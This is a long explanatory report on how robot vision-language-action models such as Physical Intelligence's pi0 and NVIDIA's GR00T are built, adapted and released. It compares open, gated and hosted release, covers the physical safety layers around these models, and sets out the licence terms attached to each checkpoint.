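# Open and Restricted Release of Robot Foundation Model Weights

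## Robot foundation models and the ways of releasing them

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, which engineers then adapt to a new robot or job. Older industrial robots, by contrast, mostly repeat a fixed program. This report mainly concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into commands for a robot's motors.

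Such a model stores what it has learned in its weights, a file of several hundred million to several billion numbers. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Some developers put the file online for anyone to download, as the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) did with its model π0, while Google DeepMind gives its Gemini Robotics action models only to selected partners. Developers of language models face the same choice, but a VLA's output moves a robot that may be near people. How much the choice matters depends on what the file contains.

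### From an instruction to a movement

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained their vision-language-action (VLA) model to clear a table by putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. At each step, the model receives two or three camera images, a text command such as "put the cup in the bin", and the current angles of the robot's joints.

The backbone is a vision-language model that processes the pictures and the words. Its developer trains it on images and text from the internet before any robot data is added. For π0 the backbone is PaliGemma, an open model from Google with 3 billion parameters. The web training may help the arm handle a cup whose shape appears in no robot recording. Black and colleagues compared π0 with a version that lacked the pretrained backbone and found that the version without it followed instructions much less accurately. That version was also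 far smaller, so, as they acknowledge, the comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size.

A second, smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, turns the result into movement. It produces an action chunk: 50 consecutive commands for the robot. For an arm with six joints and a gripper that makes 50 rows of seven numbers, and at the model's top rate of 50 commands a second it covers one second of motion. The network fills the 350 places with random numbers and then corrects them in ten small steps, a method called flow matching:

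$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

Here $A$ is the chunk, $o$ is the input the model has just received, and $v_\theta$ is the correction the network predicts. The counter $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk). During training, engineers blend recorded human demonstrations with noise, and the network learns to predict the direction that leads back to the demonstration. The network learns from the demonstrators to close the gripper once the fingers surround the cup, so nobody writes a rule for it.

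The chunk then goes to the low-level controller, the software or firmware that drives the motors towards each commanded position. VLAs seldom set motor torque themselves. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a 2025 survey, describes them as giving the controller targets for position, force or stiffness. When the arm has finished the chunk, the cycle starts again with new camera images. Reaching, grasping, lifting and letting go each take one or more chunks.

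The arm cannot react to anything that changes between two images. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) describe a much smaller open model built the same way. In their tests on real arms, the robot carried out all 50 commands before the model received a new image. At 30 commands a second, that takes about 1.7 seconds, during which the arm would not respond to a hand reaching into the bin. They also built a variant that requests the next chunk of commands while the arm is still moving, which shortens the gap.

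Longer jobs usually involve a planning model as well as the model that controls the robot. Given "clear the table", the planning model passes on instructions such as "pick up the cup" and "put the cup in the bin" one at a time. Black and colleagues used such a planner for some of their tasks, and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this two-model arrangement as common in humanoid robots.

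### Why a downloaded checkpoint rarely works on a new robot

The seven numbers in each row have meaning only for a particular embodiment, that is, a robot body with its joints, hands and cameras. *openpi lab*, one user's published notes, describes work with two robots, one recorded at 10 commands a second and the other at 30. Playing the first robot's chunk at the second robot's rate would run the motion three times too fast. On one of the robots, the value 1.0 meant an open gripper in the training data but a closed one on the robot's own command line. An arm with that fault would reach the cup with its gripper closed and open it when it should grasp.

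Inconsistent camera labels cause similar trouble. Shukor and colleagues found that the label "laptop" in public robot datasets could mean a view from above, the side or the wrist, and they sorted the views by hand because the inconsistency hurt training. The model also works on rescaled numbers, so each new robot needs its own scaling statistics. Physical Intelligence's engineers warn in the documentation for *openpi*, the repository that holds π0, that a joint that rarely moves can produce enormous values after rescaling.

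A released model can be adapted to a new robot by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small amount of data from that robot. The amount needed varies by task and by source. Physical Intelligence found 1 to 20 hours sufficient for a variety of tasks, though Black and colleagues used 100 hours or more for the hardest ones. Shukor and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations per task. According to Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, a completely new robot needs fewer than 200 examples.

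These figures describe the effort involved and are weak evidence of reliability. gmagazine, summarising that model's card, reports that adding data raised success on one low-cost arm from 6.7% to 53.3%, so nearly half the attempts still failed. Shukor and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA to put a toy brick in a box. On the same arm, it scored 90% when the brick lay in positions from the demonstrations and 50% when it lay in new ones.

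A checkpoint can work straight away if the user's hardware matches the hardware it was trained on. Physical Intelligence published versions tuned for DROID, a standard research set-up built around one make of robot arm, and reports that they followed instructions in rooms absent from the training data. For users with other hardware, the company says π0 "may or may not work for you".

So a user who wants the cup in the bin needs a good deal besides the weights:

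- a robot arm that accepts commands from a computer, and two or three cameras in fixed, known places;
- a graphics card, with more than 8 GB of memory to run π0, more than 22.5 GB for a light form of fine-tuning and more than 70 GB for the full form;
- a way for a person to steer the arm through the task while the computer records images, joint positions and commands;
- some code that connects the model's output to the robot's controller.

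A university laboratory could do all of this. SmolVLA is easier still to use, since it has 450 million parameters, trains on a single graphics card and runs on a 3D-printable arm with cheap motors. The remaining obstacle is mostly labour, and the fall from 90% to 50% suggests that this labour must be repeated whenever the setting changes.

### Where safety can sit

If the cup is full of hot coffee, or a child has a hand in the bin, four parts of the system could prevent an injury.

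The first is the language model that interprets the request. Semantic safety means recognising that an instruction or situation is dangerous because of its meaning, for example a request to turn a full cup of coffee upside down over someone's hand. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report, describes testing this ability with questions drawn from real injury records. The report also notes that the robot models inherit safety training from Gemini, the company's general language model. That training covers harms such as hate speech and bad medical advice, so it applies to what the robot says and hardly at all to physical dangers.

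Some VLAs cannot refuse an instruction in words, even if their backbone would have. OpenVLA's developers warn in the repository for this open VLA from 2024 that attempts to generate language with the model will not work, because they trained it only to output actions.

The next part, the action policy, chooses movements based on what the robot senses. A policy can learn to slow down or stop near people if its training rewards that. Google DeepMind designed its models to stop when a person enters the working area, but in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* it calls the feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The same caveat applies to any learned behaviour, because it occurs with some probability and may change when a user fine-tunes the model.

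The low-level controller can impose limits that do not depend on learning. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) gives a worked example from an arm that builds a wooden puzzle. The learned policy there is not a VLA, but the safeguards around it would look the same:

- Software stops each joint 5 or 10 degrees short of its mechanical limit.
- An outside force above 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-litre bottle of water, halts the motion.
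- The gripper may not leave a box one metre square and 80 centimetres high.
- Every emergency stop takes effect within 100 milliseconds.

Finally, *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) lists safeguards in the hardware itself: springy joints that absorb shocks, contact sensors, soft materials and the emergency stop button.

None of the four can replace the others. A 5-newton cap would protect the child's hand from being crushed but would not prevent a coffee spill, since a cup tips with very little force. A language model that recognises hot coffee does not control how hard the gripper squeezes.

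A weights file contains the action policy and whatever the backbone retains from its earlier training. A separate planning model is available only if the developer publishes it too. The controller's limits and the stop button are part of the robot, so an open release neither removes the force limits from a well-built industrial arm nor adds them to a home-made one. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue at MIT, records no guardrails or shutdown procedure for OpenVLA and notes that it is a base model.

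Restricted models also depend on safety layers outside the model. In the *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, Google DeepMind recommends connecting its VLA to a reasoning model for semantic safety and to a hardware-specific controller for collisions and force. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a blog post by Autonomous Intelligence, interprets recent industrial robot standards as treating safety as a property of a particular application, never of a robot alone. If that reading is right, no developer can certify a checkpoint as safe in advance, whether it is open or closed.

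### The forms of release

Developers release models in more ways than "open" and "closed" can describe. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) proposed six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that each step toward openness lowers the risk of concentrated power but weakens control over misuse. For robot models, it helps to distinguish seven forms of release.

| Form of release | What the user gets | What the developer can still do |
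|---|---|---|
| Demonstration only | Videos, a paper, test scores | Everything, since nobody outside can run the model |
| Hosted interface | The model's outputs, over a network | Refuse requests, keep logs, cut off a user, change the model |
| Trusted testers | Early access under an agreement, sometimes with a local copy | Choose the users and end the agreement |
| Gated download | The weights, after accepting terms or applying | Keep a list of recipients and close the gate to new ones |
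| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with some uses forbidden | Take legal action over a breach |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, with few conditions | Very little beyond publishing a better version |
| Full release | Weights, code and training data | The same |

The table's order follows how much the developer hands over, not how many people gain access. Google offers its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to any developer through a hosted interface, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The On-Device VLA sits further down the table because it runs on the tester's own machine, even though far fewer people can use it.

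Demonstration was once the usual form of release. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) wrote in *OpenVLA* that one reason for their work was that existing vision-language-action models were "largely closed and inaccessible to the public".

Hosting appeals to cautious developers because it preserves the most control after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this approach, known as structured access, as an interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Hosting is technically possible for action models, since the openpi code already lets π0 run on one computer and stream commands to a robot elsewhere. But a robot arm that depends on a network slows down when the connection is slow and stops when it fails, and Google DeepMind gives this as the reason for building a version of its model that runs on the robot.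 Hosting therefore suits robots less well than chatbots, and in practice developers often choose between sharing the model with a few testers and publishing the weights.

Public releases of model weights differ mainly in their legal terms and in what is released with the weights. Before version N1.7, the licence for GR00T, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, limited users to research and prototypes. In *EARLY ACCESS*, NVIDIA announced terms that allow production use. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, modification and redistribution as long as the user keeps the notices.

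What a developer publishes with the weights can matter more than the licence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which components are public. A VLA's weights would be close to useless to most people without the scaling statistics and fine-tuning code. Publishing the training data also lets people check what the model was trained on, which they cannot do from the weights alone. Shukor and colleagues released their training data, about 22,900 recorded episodes from 481 public datasets, along with the model and code, so anyone can check whether the recordings include a human hand near a box.

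### Four licences in one model

A single VLA can be subject to four sets of terms, one each for the code, the weights, the backbone and the training data. OpenVLA's developers, for example, released its code under the permissive MIT licence. However, they built the model on Meta's Llama 2 language model, and they state that the weights therefore fall under the Llama Community License. The training data comes from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 separate robot datasets. It is less clear whether the terms on that data bind someone who uses only the weights, and the repository's licensing note does not address this.

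π0 has the same split in a milder form. The *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, an unofficial conversion of the model, includes both licence files that come with openpi: Apache 2.0 for Physical Intelligence's part, and Google's Gemma terms. A firm that wants to sell a table-clearing robot has to satisfy both, so the label on the code repository can make a model look freer than it is.

Even the licence for one layer of a release can be unclear. NVIDIA says on its developer site that GR00T N1.7 is released under Apache 2.0. On the model's download page, the user hrayo712 pointed out that the model card lists the NVIDIA Open Model License instead and asked which one applies.

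## Physical Intelligence: π0 and the openpi repository

On 4 February 2025, three months after first showing π0, Physical Intelligence put the model's weights online in the openpi repository. The release contained two base models, several checkpoints the company had fine-tuned for particular robots, and the code to run all of them or train them further.

A base model is a starting point for others to train further. Physical Intelligence trained the π0 base model on Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of robot datasets, and on recordings from seven of its own robot platforms. Unlike π0, the other base model, π0-FAST, represents an action chunk as tokens, the small units in which language models process text, and predicts them one after another. The company found that π0-FAST followed instructions somewhat better than π0 but needed four to five times as much compute to run.

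The fine-tuned checkpoints mainly show what the models can do. Two control DROID, the single-arm research set-up, and collaborators filmed them at sites including the University of Montreal and KAIST in South Korea. Others make ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed robot, fold towels or scoop food. Another runs in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks.

Collaborators tried openpi before the launch, and Hugging Face prepared a PyTorch version. By the end of the day after the launch, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, had recorded 937 GitHub stars and 57 forks for the repository.

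Physical Intelligence does not list recordings from its own robots among what openpi provides. Its base models draw on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, so outsiders can adapt π0 but cannot repeat its training or inspect all the data behind it. The company partly addressed this in June 2025 by adding instructions for training on the full, public DROID dataset. In the repository's README, it describes these as an approximate version of the pipeline behind its own π0-FAST checkpoint for DROID.

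### π0.5 and the models that followed

The largest addition came in September 2025, when the company published the weights of π0.5. In April, it had said the model could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never encountered. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* model card, the training data included web images, spoken coaching from people and about 400 hours of demonstrations on mobile robots. The openpi version supports only flow matching to produce actions.

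No later model appears to have followed it into the repository.

| Model | Announced | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | In openpi since February 2025 |
| π0-FAST | January 2025 (its action tokeniser) | In openpi since February 2025 |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | In openpi since September 2025 |
| π*0.6 | November 2025 | No sign of a release |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | No sign of a release |

The evidence for the last two rows is indirect. Physical Intelligence mentions publishing weights in only one of the 15 posts listed on its website, the one from February 2025. That alone proves little, since the company announced the π0.5 weights in the README without a separate post. But RepoPilot's *Physical-Intelligence/openpi* (2026), a machine-written summary from June 2026, still lists the same three model families, and in October 2026 the company linked only π0 and π0.5 to openpi. Construction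 Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* calls π0.5 open-weight and widely used, but not the company's most advanced model.

Physical Intelligence offers its newer models through an API, a hosted interface for which it opened a waiting list on 13 October 2026. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how a customer uploads recordings, starts fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and then connects a robot to the finished model through a hosted gateway. Understanding Robots, in *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry*, compares such services to those for language models, whose customers never receive the weights. Generalist, another robotics start-up, opened a similar waiting list on the same day.

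Physical Intelligence justifies the API by its convenience. It argues that developers need computing power and complicated data pipelines even with an open model, and that a hosted service removes those needs. It also says it can update hosted models rapidly. The company posed two questions for the service, neither about safety: whether its models suit many industries, and how easily customers can improve their robots.

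Convenience is a good reason to host a model but a weaker reason to withhold its weights, because a company can host a model and still release them. Physical Intelligence's wish to sell access probably matters more. Understanding Robots discusses the API in those terms, although the company has not given that as its reason. Hosting a model without releasing its weights lets the company keep the control it gave up with π0.

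Hosting also makes robots depend on a network connection again. The Japanese article on the launch, *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (Nakamura, 2026), reports that the company acknowledged connection problems in some early uses. Customers must still connect the model to their robot, test it on site and deal with its failures. Physical Intelligence had prepared for delays. In June 2025 it described a system that keeps large models precise and fast when their commands arrive late. Two of its partners show that the approach can work in a business. Weave Robotics uses its models to fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry, and Ultra uses them to pack warehouse orders.

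The gap between open and hosted models could matter a great deal to users. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the newer model performs tasks absent from its training data, and that a new robot used it to fold laundry although no laundry data had been recorded on that robot. If these results, which are the company's own, hold up elsewhere, hosted models will take much less work to adapt than π0, and the public will have the versions that are harder to use.

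### The company's case for openness

Physical Intelligence's immediate aim in opening π0 was to let anyone try fine-tuning it for their own robots and tasks. The company also believes that future AI systems will need experience of the physical world to reason about cause and effect, and it hoped that wide access to π0 would speed progress towards such systems. It further justified the release by arguing that the hardest problems in robotics lie ahead and that the field will have to solve them together.

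The company also had self-interested reasons for the release. It asked users to report what worked and said their reports could guide its research. It also invited firms to become partners and have the models customised.

Physical Intelligence mainly compared openpi to open language models. It wrote that these had led to a "Cambrian explosion" of applications, research methods and products, and it hoped openpi would do the same for robots. It expected creative uses and, in particular, more public sharing of robot data.

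Some evidence supports this. Intel's developer documentation includes a page on π0, and RepoPilot counted 20 active contributors to openpi in mid-2026. The fine-tuning instructions ask users to convert their recordings into the format of LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, which should make the data easier to share. None of this measures how much of the activity would have happened without the release, and Physical Intelligence has published no estimate.

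The analogy is weakest on ease of use. Someone who downloads an open language model can type a question and get an answer within minutes, while most π0 users must first set up a robot and record demonstrations. Physical Intelligence also compared only the benefits, without discussing the harm people have done with open language models or whether robot models might lead to similar harm.

A year later, in "The Physical Intelligence Layer", Physical Intelligence (2026) again predicted a Cambrian explosion, this time in robotics applications. It now drew the comparison with language models that developers use through APIs. Open weights and API access have both helped people build products with language models, so the two posts do not contradict each other, but the later argument gives no reason to publish weights.

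### What the caveats cover

Physical Intelligence's main caveat, given in both the release post and the README, is that the release is an experiment. The company developed π0 for its own robots, which differ from ALOHA and DROID, and does not expect every attempt to adapt the model to succeed, so it warns that π0 may or may not work for a given user.

Physical Intelligence also warns that the ALOHA checkpoints may be sensitive to how a user has arranged the robot, although it did run them on a station that was not in the training data. It says the DROID version of π0 may follow commands less well than the DROID version of π0-FAST. It also says the demonstration checkpoints may fail in other settings because it fine-tuned them on fairly small datasets.

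All of these warnings concern whether the robot will do the task. A robot can also cause harm, such as by swinging its arm into a bystander or dropping a hot pan. The release post and the README contain no advice about keeping people out of reach, limiting force or fitting an emergency stop, and neither mentions deliberate misuse. The only README passage labeled "WARNING" concerns a software patch that can permanently alter a Python library on the user's computer.

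The README describes ways to try a model without a physical robot, including several simulated environments and a script that feeds the model random observations. Cautious users could start there, but Physical Intelligence presents these as tools for testing and evaluation. Simulating a task with a towel gives little indication of what happens when a person reaches across the table.

Ecosyste.ms found no security policy or threat-model file in openpi the day after the release, though such files usually cover software flaws and seldom cover injuries. None of the 15 posts on the company's website, which run to October 2026, has safety as its announced subject. Their one-line descriptions mention topics such as generalisation, memory, speed and precision, but the posts themselves may still discuss safety.

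This omission is defensible because most early users were probably laboratories with their own safety rules, and force limits belong in the robot's controller, which Physical Intelligence does not supply. But the company offered π0 to "everyone", and some of those people will have a cheap arm at home and no safety officer. A paragraph in the openpi README recommending separate safeguards, like the one in Google DeepMind's On-Device model card, would take almost no effort to add. It would not stop careless users, but inexperienced ones would learn what is missing.

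### Apache for the code, Gemma for the backbone

Physical Intelligence's part of π0 is licensed under Apache 2.0, and Google's Gemma terms also apply because the model has a PaliGemma backbone. *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, the unofficial conversion, includes both licence files, the notice that Google requires, and an instruction to read Google's list of prohibited uses.

Other pages are less clear about the licence. Hugging Face hosts a conversion of π0.5 for LeRobot, which a Hugging Face staff member tagged with the Gemma licence. According to the model card's text, the model follows openpi's licence. Both can be true if openpi's licence means the two files together. Ecosyste.ms lists only Apache 2.0 for the repository, and RepoPilot lists a "permissive license" and rates the project as safe to depend on. A firm that relied on either would miss Google's conditions.

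Those conditions do appear to bind someone who fine-tunes π0. The argument from the wording of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* has four steps:

1. The terms cover a list of models, and PaliGemma is on it.
2. They also cover "Model Derivatives", which include any modification of a listed model and any work based on one. Physical Intelligence made π0 by training PaliGemma's weights further, so π0 fits the definition.
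3. A fine-tuned π0 is a further modification, so it fits as well.
4. Using or modifying any part of such a model counts as accepting the terms, wherever the user obtained it.

A user who has never visited a Google website can therefore be subject to Google's terms, though a court might not enforce them.

The definition is less clear for copies made indirectly. Google also counts a new model as a derivative if someone trains it on Gemma's outputs to make it "perform similarly to Gemma". Suppose an engineer records the movements of an arm running π0 and trains a new network to imitate them. That network would behave like π0, but PaliGemma does not move robots, so it is hard to say whether the network performs similarly to Gemma.

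Anyone who passes on a fine-tuned π0 must also write Google's use restrictions into their agreement with the recipient, supply a copy of the terms, mark the files they changed and include a short notice. Google counts hosting as distribution, so a firm whose customers' robots call a fine-tuned π0 over a network has the same duties except for the notice. The rule may also apply to Physical Intelligence's own API. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 uses Google's Gemma 3, which is also on the list. If the API serves π0.7, its customers should find Google's restrictions in their contracts, unless the two companies have agreed otherwise.

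The restrictions forbid breaking the law and any use prohibited by a separate policy. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), in the version dated 21 February 2024, covers infringing other people's rights, dangerous or illegal activities, misinformation and sexually explicit content. Google clearly wrote it with text and images in mind, since most of the examples concern spam, hateful messages, malware, impersonation and similar content.

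A few of the policy's prohibitions could still apply to a robot. It forbids users to "perform or facilitate dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", which would cover using a robot arm to hurt someone. It also forbids tracking people without their consent, which could matter for a mobile robot with cameras. But it does not mention weapons, and it sets no conditions on operating machinery near people. Running a fine-tuned π0 without a force limit beside a child might break the rule against dangerous activities, but that depends on how one reads "dangerous", and none of the examples under the rule concerns an accident.

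If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy, including fine-tuned ones. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", without explaining how it could do that to a file on someone else's computer. Under the terms, users are solely responsible for a model's outputs and their consequences. Google defines output as the model's "information content", which probably includes motor commands.

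In spring 2026 Google dropped these conditions for its newest models. It released *Gemma 4* (2026) under Apache 2.0, so a developer who builds a VLA on Gemma 4 will face no such list of forbidden uses. The older terms still apply to PaliGemma and Gemma 3, and therefore to π0. Physical Intelligence cannot remove them by changing its own licence. It would need Google's permission or have to retrain the model on a different backbone.

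## NVIDIA: GR00T and its move from research-only to commercial terms

NVIDIA loosened the terms on its models while Physical Intelligence was moving its newest models behind an API. In March 2025, NVIDIA released GR00T N1, a VLA for humanoid robots, which it called "the world's first open foundation model" for general humanoid skills. Anyone could download the weights, but NVIDIA did not allow their use in products. The same was true of N1.5 and N1.6. NVIDIA first allowed commercial use with N1.7 in April 2026, though its pages are inconsistent about which licence grants that permission.

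Like π0, GR00T N1.7 has a backbone followed by a smaller network that produces action chunks. NVIDIA (2026) tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid and two other robots with two arms. The model needs a graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory to run, about twice what π0 needs.

### Research-only weights under an "open" name

NVIDIA released N1's code under Apache 2.0 and its weights under the "NVIDIA License". In *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, park10 wanted to fine-tune the model for industrial robots and asked what these terms meant for a commercial product. NVIDIA staff replied that the weights were for research only because of the licences on the pretraining data. They said there was no process for buying a commercial licence either, since "it's a data issue, not a license choice".

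The explanation is plausible, because a company that restricts commercial use in order to charge for it will normally have something to sell, and NVIDIA had nothing to offer park10. But it comes from a single forum reply that outsiders could not check. In a copy of the N1 model card on the site AlphaNeural, NVIDIA (2025) lists the dataset licences only as "Release Legal Tracker (GR00T-N1)", apparently the name of an internal file, and leaves the word "Insert" in front of the release date. The card lists robots, people and simulators as sources of the data, but does not show whose licence prevented commercial use.

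NVIDIA also misstated its own terms for the next model, N1.5. The model card first described N1.5 as "ready for commercial/non-commercial use", directly above a link to a March 2022 licence with "Noncommercial" in its file name. NVIDIA's *Update README.md* changed the description to "ready for non-commercial use" in a one-line edit and left the link unchanged. Until then, a firm that read the description but not the licence could have concluded that NVIDIA allowed it to sell a robot running N1.5.

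The corrected model card for NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* still lists startups and companies among the intended users and suggests that the model will reduce their training costs. These users could experiment with it, but they would have needed another model before shipping anything.

N1.6 followed in December 2025. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) reports that it outperformed N1.5 in simulation and on three real robots. Its model card, NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, links to the same non-commercial licence. In a press release, NVIDIA nevertheless listed N1.6 among the "open models" that let developers skip expensive pretraining and concentrate on building robots, although it was open only in the sense that people could download the weights.

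### Commercial permission in N1.7

NVIDIA announced N1.7 on 17 April 2026 as ready for factory use, with a licence for "production deployments today" in material handling, packaging and inspection. NVIDIA had trained N1.6 on a few thousand hours of recordings of robots that people controlled remotely. For N1.7, it added 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore while they worked, and it reports that increasing this video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average task completion rate. If research-only robot recordings had caused the earlier restriction, replacing them with video that NVIDIA had the rights to would have removed it.

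That link is a guess, since NVIDIA has not published which recordings, if any, it dropped, and N1.7 still learned partly from robot demonstrations. The backbone also changed, but NVIDIA's descriptions of the old one conflict. Its research page for N1.6 gives it as an internal Cosmos model, while the N1.7 documentation gives it as Eagle, a different NVIDIA model.

A factory could lawfully run N1.7 in April, but NVIDIA did not yet guarantee the model's stability. The repository's README, *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T*, labels N1.7 "Early Access" and offers it for experiments, prototypes and research. NVIDIA reserves "production deployment with commercial support" for a later general release, along with complete benchmarks and a validated set of features.

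NVIDIA had a good commercial reason to remove the restriction. It earns its money from hardware, and wider use of open models means more processors to run them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026). The GR00T model cards list only NVIDIA chips as supported hardware. A firm that sells a thousand robots needs a processor in or near each one, while a laboratory with a research-only model buys one or two graphics cards.

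NVIDIA pays for pretraining itself. A user's copy of the N1.7 model card includes an energy estimate, under the heading "Internal Only", in which NVIDIA assumes 256 processors running for 120 hours. That is a small amount of computing for a company that, according to Infobae, has committed more than $100 billion over five years to data-centre and cloud capacity, increasingly to train open models.

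NVIDIA also argues that companies can train their own versions of an open model without sending their data elsewhere. Kari Briski, a vice-president, told reporters that open models are a long-term commitment and that NVIDIA contributes more models and data than anyone else to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. NVIDIA confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the site. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promoted an open letter urging American lawmakers not to restrict open models. These arguments are about open models in general, mainly language models, and do not cover the harm a robot might do to a bystander.

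### Two licences with nearly the same name

NVIDIA has two general licences for open models, and both could plausibly apply to some version of GR00T. NVIDIA last modified the Open Model License Agreement (the "2025 licence") on 24 October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). On 2 April 2026 it released the Open Model Agreement (the "2026 agreement"), which drops several of the earlier conditions (NVIDIA, 2026).

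| Subject | 2025 licence | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Perpetual, but revocable under listed conditions | Perpetual and irrevocable |
| Removing a guardrail | Ends the user's rights unless a similar guardrail replaces it | No such condition |
| Ethics | Use must be consistent with NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms | No such condition |
| Later changes | NVIDIA may update the terms to comply with the law; users must accept or stop | No such condition |
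| Infringement lawsuits | A user who sues over the model loses the licence to it | The same, and also for suing over its output |
| Credit | A notice, plus "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" where a Cosmos model is involved | Keep existing notices |
| Indemnity | User covers NVIDIA against claims by third parties | The same |
| Export and sanctions law | User must comply | The same |

Both documents allow commercial use and let users own the models they derive. Under both, NVIDIA provides the weights without warranty and accepts no liability to users beyond what the law imposes.

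The guardrail clause is the only one of these conditions aimed directly at safety. Suppose NVIDIA released a GR00T checkpoint with software that halted the arm whenever a hand appeared in the camera image. Under the 2025 licence, a warehouse operator that switched this off to work faster would automatically lose its rights. If it installed a light curtain instead (a sensor that stops the machine when something crosses a beam), it would probably keep them, because the clause allows a substantially similar guardrail that suits the use. Under the 2026 agreement, the operator could switch the software off without replacing it and keep its licence.

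NVIDIA's power to update the terms could matter as much. If a government imposed new rules on robot models, NVIDIA could add them to the terms for everyone using a model under the 2025 licence, including people who had downloaded it years earlier. It gave up that power in the 2026 agreement.

The 2026 agreement is freer than the 2025 licence in some respects but less explicit about patents. The 2025 licence lets users "make", "sell" and "import" the model, which are acts that patents usually control. The 2026 agreement lists copying, adapting, displaying, sublicensing and distributing, which are matters of copyright. Its wording closely follows Apache 2.0 but omits that licence's separate patent clause. Because the agreement confirms at the start that the models are commercially usable, a court might well read a patent permission into it, but cautious robot makers will probably ask NVIDIA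 to clarify.

The 2026 agreement also contains a broad indemnity that is easy to overlook. Apache 2.0 requires users to indemnify the original developer only if they offer customers their own warranty. The 2026 agreement repeats that provision almost word for word, but the end of the same paragraph also requires users to indemnify NVIDIA against any third-party claim arising from their use or distribution of the model. If a humanoid running GR00T broke a worker's arm and the worker sued NVIDIA, the firm operating the robot would have to cover the claim. Liability law would determine whether the worker could win.

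### Which terms govern which checkpoint

The terms for the three older models are fairly clear, since the restriction NVIDIA's staff describe matches the one in the model cards, even where the licence name varies. The terms for N1.7 are harder to determine.

| Release | Terms NVIDIA names for the weights | Commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| N1 (March 2025) | "NVIDIA License", research only according to staff | No |
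| N1.5 (2025) | Non-commercial licence of March 2022 | No |
| N1.6 (December 2025) | The same; the safety card names "NSCL V1" | No |
| N1.7 base model (April 2026) | Apache 2.0 in the README, 2025 licence on the card | Yes |
| N1.7 tuned to move an apple (July 2026) | 2026 agreement | Yes |
| GR00T whole-body controller | 2025 licence | Yes |

The README describes N1.7 as "fully commercially licensable under Apache 2.0", while the model card lists the Open Model License Agreement. The user hrayo712 asked about this contradiction, but no reply is visible.

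The card is probably the better guide to the weights because it accompanies the file that users download, whereas the README comes with the code. NVIDIA had already licensed N1's code and weights separately. It did so again for the whole-body controller, a learned model that turns GR00T's output into movements of a humanoid's legs, arms and hands. The controller's *License* explicitly places the source code under Apache 2.0 and the trained weights under the Open Model License. However, the README's sentence refers to the model by name and is not limited to the code, which counts against this reading.

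The dates make it less certain that the N1.7 card names the intended license. NVIDIA announced the model two weeks after releasing the 2026 agreement, yet the card carries the older title. Someone may have reused an old card or confused the two names. In July NVIDIA published a version fine-tuned on 402 human demonstrations of picking up an apple, and its *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) places that version under the 2026 agreement. The fine-tuned model therefore appears to have looser terms than its base model. NVIDIA can do that because it owns both, but the mismatch looks more like an accident than a policy.

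A firm can sell a robot running N1.7 under any of these readings, but its obligations differ. Apache 2.0 would give it a patent licence and impose no general duty to indemnify NVIDIA. The 2025 licence would impose that duty, along with the guardrail condition and the Trustworthy AI terms. The sensible course is to comply with the 2025 licence until NVIDIA settles the matter, particularly for a firm that also uses the whole-body controller, since it must meet those terms for the controller anyway.

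### The gated backbone

N1.7's backbone is Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained to reason about physical scenes. Access to the model on Hugging Face is gated. On the model card, *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, NVIDIA asks users to tick a box to accept a September 2025 version of the Open Model License and confirm that they are adults with authority to accept it. NVIDIA stores the information they submit. The card repeats the guardrail clause in a separate note, where users are more likely to see it than in the full licence.

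The gate on the backbone gives NVIDIA a list of people who have agreed to the terms, but it probably does little to limit who has the weights. Someone could apparently get most of the backbone by downloading the ungated N1.7. The backbone has about 2.4 billion parameters and N1.7 has about 3 billion, so the backbone would make up most of N1.7 if NVIDIA kept it whole. The README describes the N1.7 base model as a 6 GB download that starts automatically on first use, and its setup steps don't mention applying for access.

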